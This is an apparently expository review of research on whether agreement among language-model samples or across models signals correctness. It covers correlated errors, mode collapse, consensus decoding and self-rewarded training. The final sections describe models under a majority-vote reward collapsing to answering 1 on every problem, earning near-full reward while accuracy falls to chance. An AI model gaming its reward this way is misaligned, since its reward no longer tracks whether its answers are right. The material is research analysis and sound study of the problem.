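Samples from one model share its preferences, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether adding votes from other models helps. They asked five open-weight models from 2025, ranging from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, yes/no questions on general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Pooling all 125 votes on a question gave no consistent gain over a single sample. Neither did weighting votes by the models' stated confidence or using the "surprisingly popular" rule, which favours answers that get more votes than the voters predict.

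Voting among GPT-OSS-20B's own samples raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% on the factual questions but lowered it from 62.5% to 38.9% on the common-sense ones. For accuracy to fall that far, many of the lost votes must have been close. On the common-sense questions where the vote went wrong, the right answer must have had at least 39% of the samples on average.

Two of the four tests were also unfavourable to any voting method. One used questions about events after the models' training data ended, and every method scored about 50%, as expected if no model had relevant information. The other used 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers discarded questions that leading models of the time could answer. The remaining yes/no questions are therefore ones on which models tend to pick the wrong side, and votes within single models were right on only 9% to 29% of them. These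 results show that a large consensus can be wrong, but not how often it is wrong on ordinary questions.

The researchers separately measured how concentrated wrong answers were on 128 problems from each of two mathematics tests, MATH and AIME, with 200 samples per problem. On problems where the most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong answers on MATH, depending on the model, and 20% to 63% on AIME. When several different models failed on the same MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

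*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger concentration on multiple-choice legal questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison slightly favors the single model, because identifying the best one requires an answer key.

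The study also found that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On four-option questions, 15 random guessers would include a right answer 98.7% of the time, so the study overstates what the group knows when it concludes that the group "knows" the answers but cannot find them by voting. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, found some GPQA-Diamond questions that all of them failed when they answered in their own words, but almost none when they chose from options. This difference is consistent with guessing.

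### Agreement with no truth to find

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had models choose a letter after a string of random characters, so knowledge about the world could not explain any agreement between them.

They could still have agreed because they liked the same letter, since two models that each choose A 70% of the time, whatever the string, agree on about half of the prompts. To remove this effect, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from how often each model uses each letter:

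κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For the two models that mostly choose A, kappa is zero. The highest kappa between two real models was about 0.35. If two such models used the four letters equally often, they would agree on 51% of the prompts. That is about as often as the pair that mostly chooses A, but these models would agree because they respond to the same strings in similar ways. For example, both might tend to choose a letter that appears in the string. The study did not identify what the models were responding to.

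The same pairs of models tended to agree at temperatures of 0 and 1, so random sampling did not create the pattern. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute it to biases the models share, which could have come from similar training data. Whatever their source, agreement above chance between different models does not prove that they are right, even after a correction for favourite answers.

The test is weaker evidence of how much agreement on real questions comes from such habits. The 0.35 figure is for the most similar pair, and other pairs agreed much less. These habits decide a model's choice when it has nothing else to go on, but they should matter less when it can answer the question. The results on random strings are therefore most relevant to questions a model can't answer.

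### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer. They used 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's, all from early 2025 or before. On HELM, two wrong models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

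Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after controlling for whether the models shared a developer. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with an increase of 5.5 percentage points in matching errors, and a shared developer with an increase of 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer had the stronger association, at 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy.

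Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy whose errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups.

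Strong models may make similar mistakes because they have few careless errors left. Their remaining mistakes would then fall mainly on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main cause. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a similar result for models that judge which of several replies is best. Leading judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models, and adjusting for difficulty hardly changed it. However, the adjustment relied on how weaker models performed, so it could miss questions that mislead only strong ones.

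Using models from different developers may not reduce shared errors much in practice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, that chance is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

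If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving both error rates instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%.

These two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for mixed pairs from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). A second model helps mainly by being accurate, and choosing one from a different family adds a small and unreliable benefit.

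### Where agreement works

Agreement is most informative on problems with many possible answers, such as those in mathematics. For the nano and mini versions of GPT-4.1, Ding found correlations of 0.47 to 0.59 between agreement and correctness on AIME, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 on GPQA-Diamond. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so careless mistakes rarely match. Even on MATH, where Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found highly concentrated errors, the most common answer was right on 74% to 96% of problems. The scatter of wrong answers must help explain why combining samples works in mathematics, because self-consistency raised PaLM-540B's score on word problems by almost 18 points without an external checker. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that combining samples works there because such checkers can filter out wrong answers.

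The results for mid-sized models are also encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest correlation in Ding's study (0.74), though from only 48 questions. Zhang and colleagues, who used Ding's GPT-4.1 data in their simulations of wrong consensus, report a typical range for how well agreement separates right majorities from wrong ones. When one right majority and one wrong majority are drawn at random, the right one has the higher agreement 61% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

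When a model is strong enough for its test, high agreement and high accuracy go together. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples on 97.4% of 77 questions, and its first sample was right on the same share. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was unanimous on only 22.1% of the questions and right on 51.9%. Voting raised the small model's score by three questions and GPT-5's by none, because the leading models repeated their few mistakes in all five samples. On 1,037 further questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no right answer wrong.

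Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They rephrased, translated or rearranged each question, rather than resampling the same prompt, and scored how consistent the answers stayed. Their main finding was that 60% of all errors had a consistency of 0.8 or more, but 90% of all answers were also that consistent. Their counts give an error rate of 5.8% among consistent answers, 34% among inconsistent ones and 8.7% overall. Keeping only the consistent answers would therefore cut the error rate by about a third while discarding one answer in ten. In 78% of the errors that pass this filter, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

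The same approach works for agents, which are models that take a series of actions with tools. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required searching several documents. Majority voting over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked much better for three of the four models:

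| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy when three runs agree | Questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Mehta attributes the difference between voting and filtering to how agents fail. A bad early search can misdirect a run, and voting can't correct this if most runs make the same search. Filtering only requires the runs to differ when the agent is going wrong, so it can work even when the right answer isn't the most common one. Agreement between runs also predicted failure better than the models' own confidence ratings, which were close to useless.

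The filter also discards many good answers. For Claude, it withheld answers to 38% of the questions, and a majority vote would have been right on about 73% of those. It also cannot catch cases where an agent behaves consistently but is wrong, which made up 5.5% to 10% of all questions. These cases accounted for 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's.

Stopping early when samples agree can also save computation, even where agreement doesn't reliably indicate a correct answer. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepts the leading answer if at least six of the first eight samples agree and otherwise continues to 64. The rule's accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of always using 64 samples, and it used 63% as many samples for Qwen and 71% as many for Llama. Ding found that stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples without changing the error rate. In both studies, the early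 consensus was usually the answer the full vote would have returned, whether or not it was correct.

### What the audits cannot separate

Most of these studies observe agreement and correctness without changing what causes them. Easy questions produce both agreement and right answers, so a correlation between the two may only reflect which questions were easy. Mehta tried to control for difficulty, measured as the average accuracy of the four models. The link between consistent behaviour and accuracy then weakened for GPT-5, Llama and Gemini, and disappeared for Claude. Agreement can still be a useful sign that a question is easy, because a user doesn't know its difficulty in advance. But it may not show which of two equally hard questions the model got right.

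Difficulty can also make unrelated models appear to share a flaw. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of questions. If the failures were spread at random, both would fail on 1%. But if all the failures fall on the hardest fifth of the questions, where each model fails half the time independently of the other, both fail on 5%. That is five times as many, though the models have nothing in common except that the same questions are hard for both. Difficulty alone could therefore explain why, in the finance study, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as Zhang, Gondara and Novikova expected from independent failures.

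Models choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting, not simply because the question is hard. The 33% baseline in Kim and colleagues' study assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, but test writers try to make some of them plausible. People drawn to the same wrong option would also match more than 33% of the time. To show that models are unusually alike, a study would need to compare them with people on the same questions.

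The answer key can be wrong too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme cases. Shared knowledge, question wording and errors in the key would all produce this pattern. A check flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as doubtful, and removing them changed the average error by about 5%, so the key was not the main cause. Mistaken grading mattered more in Mehta's study, where about 30% of the consistent answers to hard questions that the program marked wrong were right but worded differently, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

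The audits also don't usually show whether a wrong consensus comes from collapse or from a mistake specific to the question. If GPT-4.1 answers C in 48 of 50 samples and the answer key lists B, it may have made a mistake in the chemistry, or it may tend to pick C whenever it is uncertain. Either way, the audit counts one confident error. Telling the two apart requires changing something that should not affect the answer, as Ding did by shuffling the options.

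Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, tested such a cause for long documents. They compared single answers with self-consistency for eight models on seven sets of long texts, and self-consistency significantly improved results in only three of the 56 combinations. In most of the tests, GPT-4o chose the best of eight samples, since open-ended answers can't be counted as votes. To find out why the method failed, they ran controlled tests in which one document among many contained the answer, and found that models rely too heavily on certain parts of a long input and that self-consistency amplifies the resulting errors. If a model overlooks the passage that contains the answer in one sample, it is likely to overlook it in the others too, so the samples can agree even though none of them used the relevant evidence.

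## Why the most typical free text can be poor

Explanations, summaries and stories have no final answer for a program to extract, so researchers usually judge agreement between them by similarity of meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which gives the text a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two texts is 1 when the directions are the same and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The agreement rate then becomes the average similarity between two replies:

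A = Σ p(a) p(b) s(a, b), summed over all pairs of replies

Here s(a, b) is the similarity of replies a and b. If s is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to Σ p(a)², and a reply gains support only from copies of itself. With graded similarity, it also gains support from every reply that resembles it a little, which helps general replies that overlap with all the others.

The "most typical" text can mean the most probable text or the one most similar to the other samples. Either can be poor even when most samples are good.

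### How a bad text becomes the most probable one

When a task has a huge number of good outputs, each of them is very improbable, even if the model nearly always produces one of them. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows how easily a bad text can then be the most probable output. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and one training example in a trillion contains one of ten bad texts instead. A model that learned this data perfectly would give each good abstract a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and each bad text a probability of 10⁻¹³. A search for the most probable abstract would return a bad text, although only one sample in a trillion would be bad. If there were only 20 good outputs, as there might be when translating a short sentence, a bad text would be the most probable output only if bad texts made up more than a third of the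 data.

Agreement also favors bad text. Two samples from the abstract model would almost never match exactly, but matches on a bad text would be about 127,000 times as common as matches on a good one.

Bad texts are easier to agree on only if they are less varied than good ones. Yoshida and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. The average sample has ten mistakes, and only about 3 samples in 100,000 have none. But the most probable story has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Careless slips in arithmetic work the same way, which is why voting helps with arithmetic.

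### Empty translations

Translation programs normally use beam search, which builds a sentence word by word and keeps only a few of the most probable partial translations at each step, so it can miss the most probable translation. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) introduces an exact search, which is guaranteed to find it. The search discards any partial translation that is already less probable than a finished one, because adding words can only lower its probability.

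A model translated 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of them, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens, the translation it rated most probable was the empty string. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search, which always finds the most probable output. Beam search worked well partly because it failed to find that output.

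Instances of such a model would seldom agree on the empty string. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) drew 1,000 samples per sentence from similar translation models. An empty translation appeared at least once for 3% to 33% of sentences, depending on the languages and test set, and in those cases it appeared only 1.2 times on average. Most samples were reasonable translations, though on average they scored lower than beam search translations. Exact matching did not help choose among them, since in the worst case all 1,000 samples differed from one another for 87% of sentences.

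Yoshida and colleagues repeated the exact search on language models from 2023. With LLaMA-7B, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, the most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%, mostly on open-ended requests. These models are small and old, so the percentages don't carry over to current ones. The argument about large numbers of good outputs still applies, because it holds even for a perfect model. Such empty replies have little effect on ordinary users, because the replies they get are sampled rather than found by exhaustive search.

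### Loops and "I don't know"

Repetition is a more practical problem, because greedy decoding is enough to cause it. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web texts and checked whether each continuation ended in a phrase repeated at least three times:

| Source of the text | Ended in a loop |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
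| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 28.94% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.36% |
| Human writers | 0.28% |

Loops reinforced themselves because each appearance of a phrase made it more likely to appear again. Unrestricted sampling avoided loops but often produced nonsense, because GPT-2 gave too much total probability to thousands of unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling excludes those tokens by drawing only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to, say, 0.95. So typical samples from GPT-2 were good only after this correction.

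Holtzman and colleagues also found that human text is much less predictable, word by word, than the output of beam search. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so the most predictable text is unlike anything a person would write. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found a strong correlation between loops in generated text and repetition in the training data.

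Looping has become less common but has not disappeared. The reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested still looped under greedy decoding. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) describes looping as part of a persistent challenge. Rewarding a model for low entropy can also produce repetition.

Early dialogue models defaulted to a stock phrase. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a model on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles. Its top-scoring reply to "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know". The phrase appeared in only 0.45% of the sentences in the data, but each specific reply can be rarer still because there are so many alternatives. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) notes that dull replies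 resemble one another more than diverse replies do.

To correct this, Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty for replies that are common whatever the message:

score = log p(reply | message) − λ log p(reply)

A related version, which scored how well the reply predicted the message, raised BLEU on Twitter conversations from 4.31 to 5.22 and roughly doubled the proportion of distinct words.

Current chat models can answer such questions, so the finding no longer holds literally. But they have milder defaults, such as the river metaphors that Jain and colleagues observed. Training on human preferences may have strengthened these defaults.

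### How training narrows replies

In preference training, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people choose. This often leads to mode collapse, a loss of variety in the model's outputs. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that raters tend to choose the reply that is more probable under a base model (one trained only to predict text), even when both are equally correct. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove the bias, because an accurate estimate of what raters like includes it.

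Suppose raters score a reply by its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. A common training objective maximises this score minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally good replies, the optimum is the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled, which is the same as lowering the temperature.

If three equally good replies start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is twice β, they end up with probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The agreement rate rises from 0.38 to 0.64, although none of the replies has improved. Without the bias, the probabilities would not have changed.

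Preference training is only one cause, and in some models a minor one. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured variety at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models. They drew 16 samples per prompt on 15 tasks and calculated the average difference in meaning between the samples.

The first stage trained the model to imitate the written reasoning of two other models, and only 38% of the base model's variety remained. Preference training then removed 4 more percentage points. A second version was then trained to imitate a broader set of examples, which raised its variety back to 62%, but preference training removed 23 points from that version. Models that skipped both stages and learned only from rewards kept 93% on average.

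The replies became more similar in meaning, but their vocabulary did not shrink. For stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the average difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who checked only for repeated phrases would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

The variety in 16 stories per prompt fell from the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct stories to 2.6, but a judge model preferred the new stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The base model is an easy opponent because it has no training in following instructions, but the result still shows that low variety doesn't prove low quality. On tasks with checkable answers, part of the lost variety was wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss came from reduced variety among correct solutions.

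Training does not always narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the texts they should imitate. But narrowing is a drawback even when the usual reply is good. *PRISM* (2026) points out that repeated samples revisit the same outputs, which makes rarer and stronger ones harder to find.

Users can recover some variety through prompting. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for several replies at once, each with a probability. According to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), this works about as well as asking for many answers without probabilities, or slightly worse.

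### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of sameness in free text, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported 25 models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0.

In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 replies was above 0.8. The average similarity between replies from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models sometimes gave identical replies, such as the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The 50 most similar replies to a request came from about eight different models on average.

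Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity figures lack a proper baseline. For reference, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. But two replies to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed replies from 43 of the original models and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between replies with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

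Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues used a model to label what each reply to "Write a metaphor involving time" compared time to. In the original data, 90.2% of 2,150 replies compared it to a river, so two replies drawn at random would both do so about 81% of the time. In a new sample from 15 more recent models, with a slightly reworded prompt, 80.5% of replies compared time to a river. Time was a favourable example, however, because its replies were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

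Neither study measured how varied people's replies would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of people might often repeat the comparison too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies for comparison, but suspected most of the submissions came from language models.

Rewording the request also helped. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea's share of the replies that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35% when the prompt either asked for something other than the usual metaphor or told the model to write as an inventive poet. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

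Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies. Reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, matched these ratings less well among replies of similar quality. Some of that drop is inevitable, because correlations fall when there is less difference to detect. But if a reward model gives different scores to equally good replies, training on those scores will favour the higher-scoring ones even though they are no better.

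### Choosing the most central reply

Majority voting doesn't work when every reply is worded differently. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from machine translation, replaces the vote with an average similarity. It draws S samples y₁ to y_S and chooses the candidate h, usually one of the samples, with the highest score:

score(h) = (1/S) Σ u(yᵢ, h)

The function u measures how good h would be if yᵢ were the correct answer. If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the method becomes a majority vote. Eikema and Aziz point out that a graded measure also protects against the empty string, because an empty translation resembles none of the others.

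*Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2026) compares two newer methods. Universal self-consistency (Chen et al., 2024) puts all the replies into one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent one. Latent self-consistency, Oh and Lee's own method, adds six specially trained tokens to the end of each reply and uses the model's internal values at those tokens as a summary of the reply's meaning. It then picks the reply whose summary is most similar to the others, with extra weight on close matches.

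A bland reply can win such a contest without any copies of itself. Suppose that someone asks for a theme for a child's birthday party and gets five replies. Four suggest a detective mystery, a pirate treasure hunt, a baking contest and a science lab. The fifth suggests "a fun theme with games, food and decorations". Assume that the specific replies have a similarity of 0.3 to each other and 0.6 to the bland one:

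| Reply | Average similarity to the other four | Quality out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each specific theme | (0.6 + 3 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.375 | 8 |
| Bland reply | 0.6 | 4 |

The bland reply wins easily, so consensus selection gives a quality of 4, while picking a reply at random would give an average of 7.2. With equal similarities like these, the bland reply wins whenever it is closer to the specific replies than they are to each other, no matter how many specific replies there are.

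The result depends on how the method weights close matches. Suppose a second detective party, with a similarity of 0.9 to the first, replaces the treasure hunt. Each detective party now has an average similarity of 0.525, still below the bland reply's 0.6. Even with latent self-consistency's extra weight on close matches, the bland reply wins narrowly. An optional version of the method, which compares each reply only with its nearest neighbours, would choose a detective party.

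### Tests of consensus selection

A typical reply can be bland or wrong, and these are separate faults. If someone asks how to keep bread from going stale, "store it properly" is true but bland. "Keep it in the fridge" is specific and popular but wrong, because bread goes stale faster there. "Slice it and freeze it" is specific and right. Consensus selection can remove a mistake that appears in only one reply, but it keeps a popular mistake and may prefer the bland reply to the useful one.

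The available tests mostly measure error. Eikema and Aziz applied minimum Bayes risk decoding to 30 samples per sentence and scored the results with METEOR, an automatic comparison with human translations. Averaged over six translation directions on the main test sets, a single sample scored 22.4, the consensus choice 28.8 and beam search 28.6. The best of the 30 samples would have scored 32.0, so the consensus choice was much better than an average sample but not the best available. Its score is somewhat inflated because METEOR was also the similarity measure used to choose it.

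Oh and Lee drew ten replies per question from three models. These are some of their results:

| Test and model | Single reply | Universal self-consistency | Latent self-consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful answers (%), Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9 | 44.2 | 43.5 |
| Truthful answers (%), Qwen3-8B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 44.9 |
| Truthful answers (%), Llama 3.3 70B | 48.0 | 50.6 | 48.8 |
| Working programs (%), Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5 | 56.9 | 57.9 |
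| Working programs (%), Qwen3-8B | 77.8 | 78.0 | 79.3 |
| Working programs (%), Llama 3.3 70B | 82.3 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| Summaries (overlap score), Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 20.1 | 21.3 |
| Summaries (overlap score), Qwen3-8B | 19.7 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Summaries (overlap score), Llama 3.3 70B | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |

Latent self-consistency matched or beat a single reply in all nine rows, mostly by small margins. But on a stricter version of the programming test, it lowered the largest model's score from 76.8% to 75.0%. Universal self-consistency raised four of the scores in the table and lowered four.

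Some of the gains may not come from consensus. On the truthfulness test, universal self-consistency chose a reply from the most common group 81.0% of the time for the smaller Llama model, compared with 93.0% for latent self-consistency. It still scored higher on truthfulness, as it did with the larger Llama model. Oh and Lee observe that universal self-consistency often relies on the model's reasoning to pick a more accurate reply that disagrees with the majority.

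These scores would barely reflect the failure in the birthday example. A vague reply makes few claims that could be false, and a program can work however ordinary its design is. The summary scores count words shared with a reference text, so conventional wording can even raise them. Together, the scores support using consensus selection to reduce errors when replies have correct content in common, but not to choose the most interesting story or the most useful suggestion.

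## Experiments that reward a model for agreeing with itself

Training experiments can test the link between agreement and accuracy more directly than the audits. Researchers deliberately increase agreement by rewarding a model whenever its answer matches the majority of its own samples, and they measure accuracy with an answer key that isn't used in the reward. Many also train a second copy of the model on the same questions but reward it for correct answers. If the two copies differ in accuracy, the reward is the likely cause, because the rest of the training is the same.

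### The training loop

Two groups proposed this kind of training in 2025. Zuo and colleagues called their version test-time reinforcement learning, because it trains a model on the very questions it has to answer. The version in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, self-rewarded training, mostly uses ordinary training sets. Both repeat the same steps:

1. Take a batch of questions without their answers.
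2. Sample a group of replies to each question from the current model, usually 8 to 32.
3. Extract the final answers and find the most common one in each group.
4. Give a reply a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one, and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Adjust the model so that replies with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
6. Start again with the adjusted model, which now supplies both the replies and the votes.

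Suppose eight replies to one question give the answers 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 20. The five replies ending in 12 get a reward of 1, and the other three get 0. A common update rule, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the group's average reward (0.625) from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (0.484). The update therefore weights each reply ending in 12 by 0.77 and each of the others by −1.29. The model becomes more likely to write the first five replies and less likely to write the other three, even if 15 is the right answer.

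Once all eight replies to a question agree, every weight is zero and the question no longer affects the model. Most versions of the loop also penalize moving away from the original model, which slows the changes.

### Early gains

The method works well at first. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on other competition problems. With each set, self-rewarded training brought the model to a peak accuracy roughly double what it started with. With two of the sets (12,000 problems from MATH and 919 from past AIME contests), it did about as well as training with the answer key. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, it reached 75% of the performance eventually achieved with the answer key. The majority answer can replace the key for the same reason that self-consistency works.

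Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, applied the test-time version to three small open models on five mathematics tests. They measured how often a single sample was right, and on how many questions at least one of several samples was right (4 to 16 samples, depending on the test). These averages over the five tests are calculated from their results:

| Model | Single sample right, before and after | At least one sample right, before and after |
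| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7%, 46.9% | 56.8%, 52.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.3%, 38.0% | 49.6%, 47.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6%, 33.2% | 46.3%, 37.0% |

Single-sample accuracy improved for all three models, but they solved fewer questions when given several attempts. Before training, for example, the Llama model solved seven of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 samples. After training, it got two problems right in every sample and the other 28 wrong in every sample. Its single-sample accuracy barely changed (6.9% before and 6.7% after), although its answers became far more consistent.

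Ye and colleagues average the two measures for each model, and Llama's average fell from 36.9% to 35.1%. Its single-sample accuracy rose by more than five points, so the fall came entirely from the second measure. At this stage, training had reduced the variety of the model's answers without making its typical answer worse. Ye and colleagues instead interpret the fall as a drop in single-sample accuracy and a sign that the model was converging on wrong answers.

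### From agreement to a constant answer

The gains disappeared with longer training on DAPO. Accuracy on the test problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps (model updates) and then fell sharply, while the copy trained with the answer key kept improving slowly. The agreement reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, and the model suddenly moved much further from its original state.

After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every problem, with a few unrelated words around it. Its whole reply to a problem about perfect squares was "espionage—" and a boxed 1. The researchers describe the text as essentially random, with very high entropy, but the final answers had almost no entropy. The same model's performance on the easier MATH problems also declined when training continued for more than two passes through them.

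Ye and colleagues measured a collapse of this kind when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems with the majority reward, using eight samples per problem. By the last 50 steps, nearly all the model's answers were 1. Each reply could earn one point for matching the majority and another for having a readable answer, and the average reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996. Over the same period, accuracy on the training problems fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The correct answer is 1 for about 2.4% of the problems, so the model would have done as well by always answering 1.

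As this collapse progressed, the errors in the majority answers increasingly favoured one answer, which the model then gave more often and which therefore won more votes. Unrelated errors would have pulled the model in many directions. Ye and colleagues prove that a gain for one answer on some questions can make it more likely on all of them.

The reasoning can remain intact even when the final answer is worthless, as it did in the two replies from Qwen2.5-3B that ended in 0. They came from step 846 of a run on science questions in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* The model improved at first in that run but collapsed after about 500 steps, and both replies earned the full reward. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a model asked to add the positions of a graph's two vertical asymptotes correctly worked out −5/3 but then answered 1.

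Ye and colleagues also found that the answer tokens moved sharply away from the original model's behaviour, while the reasoning tokens moved much more slowly. This fits the reward, which depends only on the answer. It doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B's text degraded along with its answers, and none of the three studies tested what causes this difference.

Reward and accuracy rise together early in training but diverge later, so the reward can't be used to decide when to stop training. That decision can instead be based on accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, and holding back 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174) was enough to find a stopping point close to the best one. Stopping there preserves the early gains, but it requires correct answers to the held-back problems.

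### Five rewards that need no answer key

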